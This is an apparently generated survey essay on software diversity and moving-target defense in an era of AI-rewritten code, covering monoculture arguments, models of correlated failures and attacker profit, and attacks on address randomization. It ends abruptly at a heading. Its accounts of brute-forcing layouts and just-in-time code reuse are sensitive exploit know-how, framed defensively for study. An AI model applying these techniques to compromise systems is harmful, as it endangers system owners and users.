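# Software diversity and moving-target defense when AI can rewrite code cheaply

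## Why identical software is a risk, and what AI rewriting might change

Software diversity is the deliberate use of different versions of a program, on different machines or side by side in one system, so that an attack prepared against one version fails against the others. Moving-target defense changes a system's layout, code or configuration often enough that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. Researchers have worked on both for decades, but for most of that time the only inexpensive differences were low-level ones that a compiler could introduce automatically. A version with different source code needed a second team of programmers. AI systems that write code have removed much of that cost, but whether their variants make an attack less valuable depends on what the attack relies on.

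A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner did not allow. An exploit is the input or program that makes use of the flaw. The Slammer worm of January 2003 exploited a vulnerability called a buffer overflow in SQL Server, Microsoft's database server. SQL Server accepted data longer than the block of memory set aside for it, and the excess overwrote adjacent memory. In a typical overflow, that memory includes the address of the code the processor will run next, so a sender who chooses the excess bytes carefully can take over the machine.

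Slammer's exploit fitted into a single 404-byte network packet, and every infected machine sent copies of it to random addresses. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that infections doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Although Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, the paper counted about 75,000 infected addresses, which is a lower bound. The worm carried no destructive code, but its traffic led to canceled flights and failed cash machines.

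A software monoculture is a population of machines that run the same software and so share its vulnerabilities. In *SoK*, a 2014 survey of automated diversity, Larsen, Homescu and colleagues write that a monoculture gives attackers an economy of scale. An attacker can download a copy of the program that the victims run, probe it at leisure, write one exploit and use it against all of them.

### The monoculture argument and the reply to it

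Eight months after Slammer, seven security specialists drew a general argument from such worms. Their paper, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), distinguished two ways of surviving failure. Redundancy, meaning spare copies, protects against random faults because one copy's failure does not cause another's. It does not protect against an attack that can reach every copy, since they all have the same vulnerability. Surviving such an attack requires diversity, meaning copies that differ, much as a farmer who grows several crops does not lose them all to one blight.

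Geer and colleagues did not expect patches to protect a population of machines running the same software. In 2003, Microsoft was issuing a mandatory patch about every six days. Many home users could not keep up, and operators of critical systems did not dare to install patches casually. Geer and colleagues wanted governments to limit any one operating system to 50% of the machines in a critical industry. Their publisher was a trade association that had warned against Microsoft's dominance during the antitrust case, which may explain their focus on Microsoft, but the argument applies to any supplier with a similar share.

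The main reply was that uniform software is cheaper to patch, administer and learn. Within three weeks of the original warning about monoculture, RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) pointed out that a company with two desktop systems has two sets of vulnerabilities to watch. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, conceded much of this, although he had co-written the warning. He wrote that one operating system locked down by experts is safer than two run by administrators who know each less well. Two systems are also little better than one, whereas the South American potato crop is resilient because it has hundreds of varieties.

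Princeton CITP's *Monoculture Debate* reports an argument that Scott Charney, then Microsoft's chief security strategist, made to Geer in 2004. If two systems split the market evenly, he argued, attackers would either learn to attack both or not bother with the second, since the Slammer worm had caused its disruption by infecting less than 0.2% of the machines on the internet. He seems right about an even split. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour, so halving the number of targets would have given little protection. Charney's argument is weaker against hundreds of variants, but nobody could supply hundreds of operating systems in 2004.

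A 2007 workshop considered the US Air Force's plan to put nearly identical software on all its desktops. Fred Schneider reported in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008) that the workshop recommended going ahead on security grounds, even without counting the savings in administration and training. Its experts believed, though they had no data to confirm it, that most break-ins exploited mistakes in how people had set up their machines. A single expert-made configuration has fewer of those mistakes than thousands of individual ones. The experts also expected attackers to turn next to flaws in the shared programs, so they advised adding artificial diversity beneath the uniform surface. Every user would have the same Windows desktop, but the memory layout would differ from machine to machine.

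That arrangement removes much of the cost objection, because users need no extra training for differences they never see. It does not settle how deep those differences can go.

### Where two versions of a program can differ

Memory layout is the shallowest level at which software can be varied. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) puts a program's code and data at random addresses each time the program starts. An exploit for a buffer overflow usually needs a specific address to jump to or overwrite, and if the address is wrong, the program normally crashes instead of doing what the attacker intended. Schneider counted this as a limit as well as a benefit, since a crash is itself a loss in a military command system that has to stay up. ASLR also leaves the flaw in place, so an attacker who can first get the program to leak an address can correct the exploit and try again.

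A compiler can go one level further and turn the same source code into different machine code. It can swap an instruction for an equivalent one, reorder instructions, use other registers or insert instructions that do nothing. These changes defend against code-reuse attacks, in which the attacker strings together fragments of code already in the program instead of injecting new code. If the fragments change or move, the attacker's sequence no longer works. But Larsen and colleagues note that a compiler has no high-level understanding of what the code is for. It can apply only semantics-preserving transformations, which keep the program's behavior the same on every valid input. This generally rules out changing the algorithm.

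A web server might send any customer's invoice to anyone who requests it by number, because the programmer forgot to check who is asking. An attacker can exploit this with an ordinary request containing someone else's invoice number. The request doesn't depend on memory addresses or a particular sequence of instructions, so changing the program's layout doesn't stop it. A randomizing compiler doesn't help either, because it preserves what the program does, and the program still doesn't check permission.

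The Linux flaw known as Copy Fail, made public in 2026, is a real case of the same kind. A logic error in the kernel's cryptographic code let an ordinary user write four bytes into the kernel's in-memory copy of a program that runs with administrator rights. Xint Code's *Copy Fail* reports that one 732-byte script, unmodified, gave full control of Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat and SUSE systems with kernels from 6.12 to 6.18. The four suppliers build their systems separately, but the differences did not matter because the exploit does not have to guess any memory offsets, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Xint Code's AI scanner found the flaw in about an hour, so the effort needed to find flaws has been falling along with the effort needed to rewrite code.

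Differences in source code can remove such flaws. Someone who rewrites a function from a description of what it does may include a length or permission check that the first programmer left out. They may also omit it again, particularly if the description does not mention it.

The deepest differences between variants are in design or language. A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents buffer overflows in code that follows its safety rules, whoever writes it. A different design can avoid a logic flaw. The fix for Copy Fail undid a 2017 optimization, and a kernel designed without that optimization would not have had the flaw. But even programs that differ this much must follow the same standards to exchange data, and Schneider's report treats a successful standard as a monoculture in its own right. If a standard permits something harmful, every correct implementation permits it.

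So a variant can hurt an attacker in three ways, which need separate names because they cost the attacker very different amounts:

- **Flaw absent.** The variant does not contain the vulnerability. No adjustment to the exploit will help, and the attacker has to find another flaw.
- **Exploit broken.** The vulnerability is there, but the exploit as written fails. The attacker must pay a porting cost, the expense of making the exploit work on this variant, which could be weeks of work or one more guess at an address.
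- **Flaw hidden.** The variant has the vulnerability and the attacker has more trouble finding it, for instance because there is no identical copy to download and study. Once found, it is as usable as ever.

A randomized memory layout could have broken the Slammer worm's exploit, while a rewritten SQL Server that checked the length of its input would not have had the flaw at all. Changes to layout and compiled code mainly work by breaking exploits, though they also make flaws slightly harder to find. Only changes to source code, design or programming language can be expected to remove a logic flaw, and they aren't guaranteed to do so.

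### Spreading variants out, changing them over time, or making them vote

The simplest arrangement gives each machine its own variant. An exploit then works on only some of the machines, and a worm can spread to fewer of them, but each machine is still exposed to any flaws in its own variant. This is a bad tradeoff inside a network whose machines trust one another, as Schneider's workshop noted, because the attacker needs only one way in and each extra variant may add a vulnerability that provides it. Using different variants protects against losing every machine at once but can make the first break-in easier.

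Moving-target defense adds change over time. Le Goues, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, in *Moving Target Defenses in the Helix Self-Regenerative Architecture*, define its aim as invalidating the knowledge an attacker needs. Their prototype keeps a program's instructions scrambled and replaces the scrambling key every 100 milliseconds. Code injected by an attacker who doesn't know the key unscrambles into nonsense, and the program most likely crashes. In an earlier attack on a system with a fixed key, each probe for the key took about 20 milliseconds. At that rate, a single attacker would get about five probes against the prototype before having to start over. The speed matters only against attackers who learn piece by piece. Le Goues and colleagues write that constant change at most doubles the work for an attacker who tries every possibility.

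In N-version programming, the variants run together. In the classic procedure, described by Baudry and Monperrus (2014) in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, separate teams write their own versions from the same specification, all versions process the same input, and the system votes on the results. An attacker then needs one input that corrupts a majority of versions in the same way. A related method compares automatically generated variants. *Automated Software Diversity*, from Galois, a research company working on a US defense program, describes variants that behave alike on harmless input and differently on malicious input, so a divergence reveals the attack.

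Unlike spreading variants across machines, voting protects each individual machine. But it multiplies computing costs and depends heavily on failure independence, which means that one version's failure on an input does not make another version more likely to fail on it. Voting also used to multiply labor costs. Larsen and colleagues judged N-version programming far too costly outside specialized fields such as aerospace and automotive software.

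### Two proposals for AI-made variants

AI-written code bears directly on that last cost. Engineers have already used AI agents to rewrite whole programs, including Bun and the software behind GitHub's Copilot agent in 2026. But a rewrite that replaces the old version everywhere only creates another monoculture, because diversity requires many versions in use at once.

Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues (2026), in *Rising From the Ashes*, put moving-target defense on a list of 16 security tasks that AI agents might revive. They name four obstacles that have kept it out of wide use:

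1. The changes must come faster than an attacker can adapt, often within seconds, and people cannot reconfigure systems at that speed.
2. The work takes expertise in compilers, runtime systems or network architecture, which only small communities have.
3. Every system has its own performance budget, dependencies and constraints, so a strategy designed for one rarely transfers to another.
4. Nobody has a workable method for deciding what to vary, how often and at what cost in speed and compatibility.

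Ciocarlie and colleagues argue briefly, without an experiment, that agents could make the defense practical by analyzing a system, generating variants of it and scheduling the changes. They don't list human effort among the four obstacles to this defense, although they do for many of the other tasks. This is probably because they mostly have in mind low-level variation (memory layout, choice of instructions, the system-call interface), which software has long been able to automate. If so, agents would mainly help to break exploits more often and on more systems. They add that agents' output varies from run to run and needs verification, and that agents with privileged access introduce vulnerabilities of their own. An agent allowed to rewrite running software every few seconds would be a very attractive target, and if every company used the same one, it would be a monoculture too.

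The other proposal targets source code and comes from a LessWrong discussion that started with a suggestion in *localdeity's shortform*, where localdeity called it a "90% awful idea". The concern was that someone who finds the right vulnerability in Tesla's software might take over five million cars and crash them all at once. Under the proposal, each car would have an AI model pick functions in the car's code, write a specification of what each one does, and then write a new function from the specification. Malicious code that works on some cars should then fail on others. As localdeity immediately noted, the rewriting would also introduce ordinary bugs, which cause crashes too. A less obvious problem is that if the model derives the specification from a function that lacks a permission check, the specification may lack it as well.

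Another participant answered that automated diversity already existed without AI, and pointed to Galois. Someone replied in a longer comment that such work deals with low-level details that are irrelevant to most modern code, and proposed a more orderly alternative to cars that edit their own code. The software's maker would have a model generate two versions of every function, keep only those that pass the tests, and give each user a random selection.

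A software maker can give each user a different version of a program without storing every copy. If each function has two versions, one bit records which one a user has, so a program with 10,000 functions needs 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, per user. Records for a million users take up 1.25 gigabytes, while separate copies of a one-gigabyte package would take up a petabyte. When the maker has to investigate a crash, it can rebuild the user's exact program from that user's record, the identity of the AI model and the random seed the model used.

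The scheme allows 2^10,000 different programs, but much of that variety is irrelevant to a given attack. If an exploit depends on a flaw in one function, there are only two versions of that function to consider. If only one version has the flaw, about half the users are safe from the exploit. If both have it, every user has the flaw, and the defender can only hope that the exploit breaks or that the flaw is harder to find.

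The commenter considered this a bigger problem than storage. It is hard to get real variety out of tuned language models, and they may all produce "the same implicit assumptions & algorithms & bugs", which would remove most of the benefit of rewriting the code. In the 1980s, researchers were already testing whether programs that people had written separately fail on the same inputs.

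## Theory: how much variants can lower the value of an exploit

An attacker who pays for an exploit wants more back than it cost. Variants can reduce the number of machines the exploit works on or raise the cost of making it work. A small illustrative model shows how much each effect matters. Its dollar figures are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

Suppose N machines are each worth v dollars to the attacker. They run k variants in equal numbers, and a share s of the variants has the flaw. The attacker pays F once, to find the flaw and write a first exploit, and then a porting cost c for each variant that has it:

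profit = sNv − F − skc

Each variant runs on N/k machines, so a variant is worth attacking only if Nv/k exceeds c.

Now take a million machines worth $1 each, a finding cost of $100,000 and 100 variants, so that each variant is worth $10,000. If every machine ran the same program, the attacker would make $900,000. With 100 variants, the profit depends on the other two numbers:

| Share of variants with the flaw | Porting cost per variant | Attacker's profit |
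|---|---|---|
| All | $5,000 | $400,000 |
| All | $50 | $895,000 |
| One third | $50 | about $232,000 |

If porting the exploit costs $5,000 per variant, it takes away more than half of the attacker's profit, even though every variant still has the flaw. At $50 per variant, it takes away almost nothing, and the defender would need more than 20,000 variants to make porting unprofitable. If porting costs less than $1 per variant, even a different variant on every machine would not make it unprofitable.

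Hiding the flaw raises F, the attacker's one-time cost. If porting costs $50 and every variant has the flaw, F would have to rise about tenfold, to $995,000, before the attack stopped being profitable. An attacker who finds the flaw in one variant also knows what to look for in the others.

So when porting is cheap, variants do little to lower the attacker's profit unless they remove the flaw. Removing it from two thirds of them cuts the profit by about three quarters, and the profit disappears once only about a tenth of the variants still have it. Whether porting is that cheap for an attacker with AI is a question for experiments.

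### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that all machines are worth the same to an attacker. This fits a criminal collecting ordinary home computers better than a spy who wants one particular server. The spy only needs an exploit for the variant that server runs, and if the server is worth $1 million, a porting cost of $5,000 won't deter them.

Variants are rarely equally common either. *Measuring Software Diversity, with Applications to Security* (Hernandez-Castro and Rossman, 2018) borrows a measure from ecology, the effective number of species, which is the number of equally common variants that would be as diverse as the actual mixture. The formula is exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each variant's share. In June 2013, Windows had 91.5% of desktop computers, Mac 7.2% and Linux 1.3%, which makes 1.39 effective systems rather than three. Even that figure overstates the protection a little,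 because one exploit would reach about 72% of machines if there were 1.39 equally common systems, whereas a Windows exploit could reach 91.5%. An attacker will port an exploit to the most common variants first and may never port it to the rest, so a hundred variants help little if most people run the same one.

How much variants help also depends on whether the attacker needs all the machines or just one. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) discuss the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates internet names into addresses. Any one working server can keep the service going, so an attacker who wants to stop it must disable all 13. If each server has a separate password to guess, that takes about 13 times the work of disabling one. If all 13 share a defect that opens a back door, the extra servers add almost no work. In the profit model,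 this corresponds to a flaw in every variant and a porting cost near zero. And if corrupting one server is enough to subvert the whole set, adding servers gives the attacker more targets.

*Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) examines a similar conflict for an electric motor that communicates with its controller over three encrypted channels. The controller takes a majority vote, so an attacker must break two channels to forge a command. Giving each channel its own key can make this substantially harder, but it does not make up for a serious weakness in the encryption itself. Using different encryption software on each channel guards against such a weakness, but it also makes it more likely that at least one channel is flawed, and an attacker who only wants to read the messages needs to break just one. If each of the three programs independently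 had a 10% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one had it would be about 27%.

### Why separately written versions fail together

The profit model takes the share of flawed variants as given. In practice, that share depends on how often people or AI models make the same mistake when they write the same program separately. Early supporters of N-version programming hoped that teams with no contact would write versions that failed independently. Two versions that each fail on one input in a thousand would then fail together on one in a million.

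Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this does not follow, even if the teams really do work separately. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write from one specification. The difficulty of an input is the proportion of those programs that fail on it. Now draw two programs at random. On any particular input their failures are independent, so if its difficulty is 0.1, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. But the input varies too, and the chance of a joint failure on a random input is the average of the squared difficulty:

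P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the value we would get if the programs failed independently. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Three populations of programs show how much the variance matters. In each, a program fails on 1% of inputs on average.

| Where the failures are | Both versions fail | Compared with independence |
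|---|---|---|
| Every input has difficulty 0.01 | 0.0001 | the same |
| 10% of inputs have difficulty 0.1, the rest none | 0.001 | 10 times as often |
| 1% of inputs have difficulty 1, the rest none | 0.01 | 100 times as often |

In the middle row, the squared mean is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0009. In the last row, every program fails on the same inputs, so a second version doesn't help.

Littlewood (1996) explains in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that if one version of an aircraft's control software fails, the input was probably a hard one, such as a landing in severe wind shear, so the other version is more likely to fail too. In the middle row of the table, a second version's chance of failing rises from 1% to 10% once the first has failed.

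A few inputs that many programs fail on can remove most of the benefit of a second version. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. Almost all use consists of one input that every program handles, but a program chosen at random has a 70% chance of failing on one particular rare input. A single program fails with probability 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.000034, but the true figure is 0.0037, so the second version prevents only about a third of the failures.

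Majority voting can even make failure more likely on inputs that most programs get wrong. On an input that 60% of programs get wrong, Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives a majority vote of three versions a 64.8% chance of failing. On an input that 10% get wrong, the same vote reduces the chance of failure to 2.8%.

Eckhardt and Lee's assumptions fit AI-written variants well. Programs sampled repeatedly from one language model with the same prompt are separate draws from one fixed population. Their failures will therefore be positively correlated whenever some inputs are harder for that model than others, however different the code looks. This formalizes the LessWrong commenter's worry about shared assumptions and bugs. The theory doesn't determine how large the correlation is. To measure it, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) applied the framework to programs from 14 language models in *Effectiveness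 of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*.

### Using different methods on purpose

The result is less bleak if the versions come from different populations. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered two development methods, A and B, which might use different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, and the formula becomes:

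P(both fail) = (mean difficulty for A) × (mean difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance measures whether inputs that are hard under A also tend to be hard under B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. Suppose difficulty under A is 0.1 on one tenth of inputs and zero elsewhere, and difficulty under B is 0.1 on a separate tenth and zero elsewhere. If failures were independent, the joint failure probability would be 0.0001. Adding the covariance of −0.0001 brings it to zero, so a program from A and a program from B never fail on the same input.

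Littlewood and Miller showed that such better-than-independent behavior is possible in theory. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that it is useful in practice, because nobody could justify assuming it for a real system in advance. But Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) reports some pairs of faults with strong negative correlation, alongside others with strong positive correlation, so it is possible outside theory too.

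Even without a negative covariance, mixing methods usually helps. The chance of joint failure for an A–B pair is never higher than the average for an A–A pair and a B–B pair. This suggests that a defender would do better using several AI models, languages and designs than taking more samples from one model. Littlewood and Miller also proved that versions should be spread evenly across the methods. For example, if a system has five versions and works as long as any one of them works, splitting them two, two and one among three equally good methods is more reliable than splitting them three, one and one.

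If B's programs are much less reliable than A's, an A–B pair can be worse than two A programs, despite being more diverse. Littlewood and colleagues note that in a majority vote among three versions, three equally reliable methods can do worse than one method used three times. All these results are averages over the programs that might have been written, so a particular pair can be much better or worse.

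### An attacker does not choose inputs at random

The formulas assume that inputs arrive as they do in ordinary use. This makes sense for aircraft software responding to the weather, but an attacker who has found an input that breaks a program can send that input every time.

In every row of the table, a single program fails on 1% of random inputs. But an attacker can pick the most difficult input, which defeats 1% of programs in the first row, 10% in the second and all of them in the third. The share s in the profit model is therefore closer to the difficulty of the worst input than to the average difficulty. If all these failures were exploitable, which most ordinary bugs are not, and porting cost $50, the attacker would lose about $500 in the second row and make $895,000 in the third. Testing single versions on random inputs would give both populations the same failure rate.

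Negative covariance also helps less against an attacker when the variants run on separate machines. It protects a voting pair because a single input must defeat both versions. If half the machines run A's version and half run B's, the attacker can find and exploit one flaw in each. This takes two searches instead of one, but the attacker may still reach every machine.

Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probability in security because, even though attacks are deliberate, the defender doesn't know which flaw someone will find first or when. They accept that after the first discovery, intruders may use the flaw intensively until someone fixes it. They add that attackers control the mix of attacks, so an average over last year's mix can mislead.

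They propose measuring a defense separately against each type of attack and choosing components with complementary weaknesses, which they call tailored diversity. For example, suppose one intrusion detector misses 1% of memory attacks and 50% of web attacks, while another misses 50% and 1%. If their misses are independent within each type, the pair misses 0.5% of either type, and the attacker gains nothing by switching. If both detectors instead missed 1% of memory attacks and 50% of web attacks, the pair would miss 25% of web attacks, and an attacker would use those, even though each detector's average miss rate across the two types would be unchanged.

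Tailoring the variants can sometimes guarantee that an exploit won't work on all of them. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses* (Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, 2011) describes a form of variant comparison in which all memory addresses begin with 0 in one copy of the program and with 1 in the other. An exploit that supplies a full address can be right for at most one copy, so the two diverge. The attacker gains nothing from probing because there is no secret to guess or leak. But an attack that doesn't use addresses, such as the request for someone else's invoice, works on both copies.

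### What changing over time adds

How much moving-target defense adds depends on how the attacker learns about the system. Against blind guessing it adds very little.

Suppose a program has M equally likely memory layouts and each guess tests one of them. If the layout stays fixed, the attacker can rule out each wrong guess, so finding the right layout takes (M + 1)/2 guesses on average, or about half the possibilities. If the layout changes after every guess, ruling out layouts doesn't help, because the new one may be a layout the attacker has already tried. Each guess then succeeds with probability 1/M, and the average number of guesses is M.

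With 65,536 layouts, the average number of guesses rises from about 32,768 to 65,536. Evans and colleagues conclude that re-randomizing can at most double the expected time of such an attack, however often the defender does it. Adding one random bit to the layout would have the same effect. Doubling a four-minute search delays the attacker by only four minutes, and a search that would take a century was already too slow to be a threat.

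Re-randomizing can add much more when information leaks piece by piece. For example, a four-byte key for instruction scrambling has about 4.3 billion possible values, but an attacker who can tell when one byte is right can guess the bytes one at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the attack takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 probes and about half that on average.

Evans and colleagues modeled a defender who changes the key after a fixed number of probes, so that the attacker has to start again. If the key changes after every four probes, the attacker must guess each of the four bytes correctly on the first try, and the chance of success per key is one in 4.3 billion. If it changes after every 100 probes, the chance is about one in 1,100, which is nearly four million times higher.

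The prototype of Le Goues and colleagues, which allows about five probes per key, is near the strong end of that range. In this model, a single attacker sending one probe at a time would need about 2.7 years on average. But Le Goues and colleagues warn that an attacker with many hijacked machines could send probes in parallel. If 20 machines each tried a different value of the current byte, the average would fall to about nine minutes. A defender therefore has to choose how often to change keys based on how many probes the attacker can send at once, which is difficult to know.

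Most wrong guesses crash the program, so a defender could change the key after each crash instead of on a timer. Evans and colleagues caution that an attacker may find a probe that doesn't trigger the change, and they favor using both methods.

The defender has even less time if one request leaks everything the attacker needs. Software can build the exploit from the leaked address automatically, so the defender would have to change the layout between the leak and the attacker's next message, a gap of roughly two network round trips. Changing it that often would take more resources than most services can spare.

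Evans and colleagues find no benefit against two other kinds of attack. One kind, such as exploiting a missing permission check, doesn't involve the randomized feature. The other makes the program apply its own secret transformation to the attacker's data, so the attacker doesn't need to learn the key.

The changes discussed so far leave the flaw in place, but rotating rewritten source code may remove a flaw and later bring it back. Suppose a third of the variants have a flaw and each machine switches to a random variant every day. An attacker with a working exploit can try it again each day. After ten days, only about 2% of machines will have avoided every flawed variant, whereas two thirds would have stayed safe if each had kept its first one. Rotation may still evict an intruder or make stolen knowledge obsolete, but it can also temporarily expose nearly every machine, including most of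 those that a fixed variant would have protected.

### Slowing a program that spreads by itself

Freedom to Tinker (2004) gave two reasons why common software suffers more from viruses and worms: it is an attractive target, and infections spread through it faster. The profit model captures only the first, because it assumes that the attacker can reach every machine directly. When infected machines infect others, diversity can also protect machines that have the flaw, by removing the routes to them.

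*Anti-fragility to Malware Spreading* uses a simple model in which machines are points in a network, with links between those that can infect each other. Each machine runs one of L types of software, and machines of the same type share a vulnerability that no other type has. An infected machine infects all its neighbors of the same type in the next time step. If machines have d neighbors on average, a newly infected one can pass the infection to about d/L others. When L is larger than d, that number is below one, and the outbreak tends to die out close to where it started.

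One simulation had 2,000 machines with an average of four neighbors each. When all the machines ran the same type of software, about 91% were infected. With five types, the ratio of neighbors to types fell from 4 to 0.8, and the infected share fell to 8%. Adding imperfect malware detection, which gave each infected machine a 1% chance per time step of being cleaned and given new software, reduced the infected share to 0.1%.

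The result holds only if no machine has too many neighbors. A popular website or central server might connect to thousands of machines, and even with five types of software, it could infect a fifth of them. These hubs therefore need extra protection in the model.

Replacing software also helps by removing infections. In the model, a network of 100 million machines with a new outbreak every 100 seconds has about 0.1% of its machines infected at any time if each one installs fresh software roughly every 116 days. This is much easier than changing keys every 100 milliseconds, but the estimate assumes that each replacement removes all the malware.

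The strongest assumption is that different types share no flaw. A hundred variants made by changing memory layouts would count as one type against a worm that could adapt its exploit automatically. AI-written variants may share some flaws and not others. If a third of the variants share the flaw that a worm exploits, an infected machine with four neighbors can infect about 1.3 of them on average, so the worm may keep spreading. To stop it, the share would have to be below about a quarter. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* instead allows different products to have vulnerabilities in common and looks for the best way to distribute the products across a network.

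The threshold also applies only to sparse networks, where each machine can infect just a few others. A worm that picks random addresses, as Slammer did, can spread from any infected machine to any vulnerable one. Diversity then slows the worm roughly in proportion to the share of machines it protects. If only a third of those machines had been vulnerable to Slammer, its initial doubling time would have been about 25 seconds instead of 8.5, still too fast for people to respond. With one in a hundred vulnerable, it would have been about 14 minutes.

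## Attack experiments on automatic randomization

A variant that keeps the flaw protects a machine only if the exploit is hard to port to it. Since 2004, researchers have tested how hard this is by attacking randomized memory layouts and compiler-made variants. In several of these attacks, a script ported the exploit in seconds or minutes, and defenders had to change how they randomized.

### What an exploit has to know

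Early buffer overflow exploits sent code to the victim and made the processor run it. Operating systems now mark each region of memory as either writable or executable, so the processor will not run code that arrived as data. Attackers therefore turned to code reuse. When a function finishes, the processor jumps to a return address stored on the stack, the area of memory that also holds the function's local data. An attacker who overflows a buffer there can replace the return address with the address of a library function that runs any command. A more flexible attack uses gadgets, fragments of a few instructions that each end by jumping to the next address on the stack. The attacker supplies a list of gadget addresses, and the processor runs the gadgets in that order.

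Such an exploit depends on where the code is and what it contains. ASLR changes only where it is, which leaves the addresses on the attacker's list pointing at the wrong bytes. But each library moves as a whole, so an attacker who learns one address can work out the others in that library.

A compiler can also change what the code contains. In *E unibus pluram*, Franz, of UC Irvine, proposed an app store with a "multicompiler" that makes a unique version of a program for every download. UC Irvine and the company Immunant later developed a multicompiler that uses a random seed to reorder functions, rearrange the stack, and vary individual instructions.

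Very small changes to a program can break an exploit. In an example from *Constraint-Based Software Diversification for Efficient Mitigation of Code-Reuse Attacks* (Tsoupidi, Castañeda Lozano and Baudry, 2020), the compiler moves one instruction one place earlier. An exploit that jumps to the old address skips that instruction, so the attacker's value never reaches the intended register. *Fool Me If You Can* (2026) distinguishes such diversification, which mainly breaks exploits, from obfuscation, which tries to hide flaws by making code hard to understand.

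Instruction-set randomization defends against injected code by scrambling a program's instructions with a secret key. It uses XOR, an operation that reverses itself when repeated with the same key. The system applies the key once when the program loads and again just before each instruction runs. Injected code goes through only the second step, so it comes out scrambled. Le Goues and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 14% in their prototype with the rapidly changing key, nearly all of it from the software that translates the instructions rather than from the key changes. The method doesn't stop code reuse, because the reused code was scrambled correctly when the program loaded. Memory that cannot be both writable and executable now stops most of the same attacks without a key.

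### Guessing the layout

ASLR can resist guessing only if there are enough possible layouts. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) attacked the Apache web server on 32-bit Linux, where the shared libraries could be in any of 65,536 positions. They gave Apache a buffer overflow modeled on a real one in an Oracle module. Apache passes requests to child processes and replaces any child that crashes with a new one that has the same layout. A wrong guess only crashed a child, so the attacker could keep guessing. A correct guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds, which revealed the address of one library function. The attack program could then calculate the addresses of all the others.

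The attack took 216 seconds on average over ten trials, ranging from 29 to 810 seconds. Porting it required no human adjustment, just a few minutes of computer time and about 6.4 megabytes of traffic. A worm using the attack would spread more slowly than Slammer did, but Shacham and colleagues doubted that the delay would be enough to contain it.

They also found problems with most of the obvious remedies. Changing the layout after every guess only doubles the expected work. Shuffling the functions inside a library doesn't help if the attacker needs to find just one of them. Without major changes to memory management, a 32-bit system could randomize at most 20 bits of an address at run time instead of 16, which would lengthen the average attack to about an hour.

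Another idea was a monitor that reacts when a program crashes too often. If it reacts to ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute and succeed in about two and a half days on average. If the monitor reacts by shutting the server down, anyone who can crash the server can take it offline.

Shacham and colleagues expected the real solution to be 64-bit processors, which would leave at least 40 bits to randomize. Guessing 40 bits at the speed of their experiment would take more than a century, but the extra bits don't help if an attacker can learn the layout without guessing.

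### Reading the layout

An attacker can also defeat basic ASLR with a memory disclosure, a flaw that lets them read parts of a program's memory. A single disclosed address is enough, so researchers proposed fine-grained randomization, which also shuffles the code within each library. The attacker would then know where one piece of code is but not where the others are.

Tsoupidi and colleagues measured how much such shuffling changes. Their compiler, DivCon, searches for instruction orders and register choices that preserve the program's behavior, and the user sets how much slower a variant may be than the best version found. They tested it on 17 functions of 10 to 30 instructions each. DivCon produced 200 variants in less than five seconds for 16 of the functions, and the remaining function had only 26 possible variants.

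When variants were allowed to be up to 10% slower by the compiler's estimate, between 63% and 99% of the pairs of variants shared no gadget at the same address, depending on the function. Nine functions had 200 variants with no estimated slowdown. These are good results against an attacker who prepares a list of gadgets from another copy of the program, but Tsoupidi and colleagues did not test the variants against a real exploit.

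An attacker may not need a list prepared in advance. In 2013, Snow, Monrose and colleagues built an attack that reads the victim's code while the exploit is running (*Just-In-Time Code Reuse*). Their program starts from one known code address, reads the surrounding memory and follows references to other code. Once it has found enough gadgets, it assembles them into the attacker's program. In a browser, a script on a web page can do all of this.

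The attack took 22.5 seconds against Internet Explorer 8 on Windows 7, using a real vulnerability from 2012. That vulnerability, an overflow, let the attacker both read memory and take control. In three other tests, which used vulnerabilities the team built, the attack took between 2.3 and 15.4 seconds.

Snow and colleagues also tried their gadget search on 52 Windows libraries that an existing tool had randomized. Its makers had reported that the tool removed about 10% of useful gadgets and probably broke another 80%. Yet the search found slightly more gadgets in the randomized libraries than in the originals, because randomization had accidentally created new ones. The makers had counted how many of the original gadgets survived, which doesn't matter to an attacker who searches for new ones during the attack. DivCon's measurements have the same limitation.

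This attack weakens the argument that giving every user a unique copy makes exploits more work for attackers. The attacker writes the search once, and it then adapts the exploit to every copy. Finer randomization doesn't prevent this as long as the attacker can read the randomized code.

A defense could change the layout faster than an attacker can read it, but this slows the system. Snow and colleagues cite a system for randomizing a running operating-system kernel that reduced speed by nearly 50% when it changed the layout every second and by over 10% when it did so every five seconds. The five-second interval would also be too slow to interrupt their fastest browser attack. Later defenses instead made code executable but unreadable, so that a memory disclosure could expose data but not instructions. They also had to hide the code addresses that programs store among their data.

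### Learning the layout from crashes

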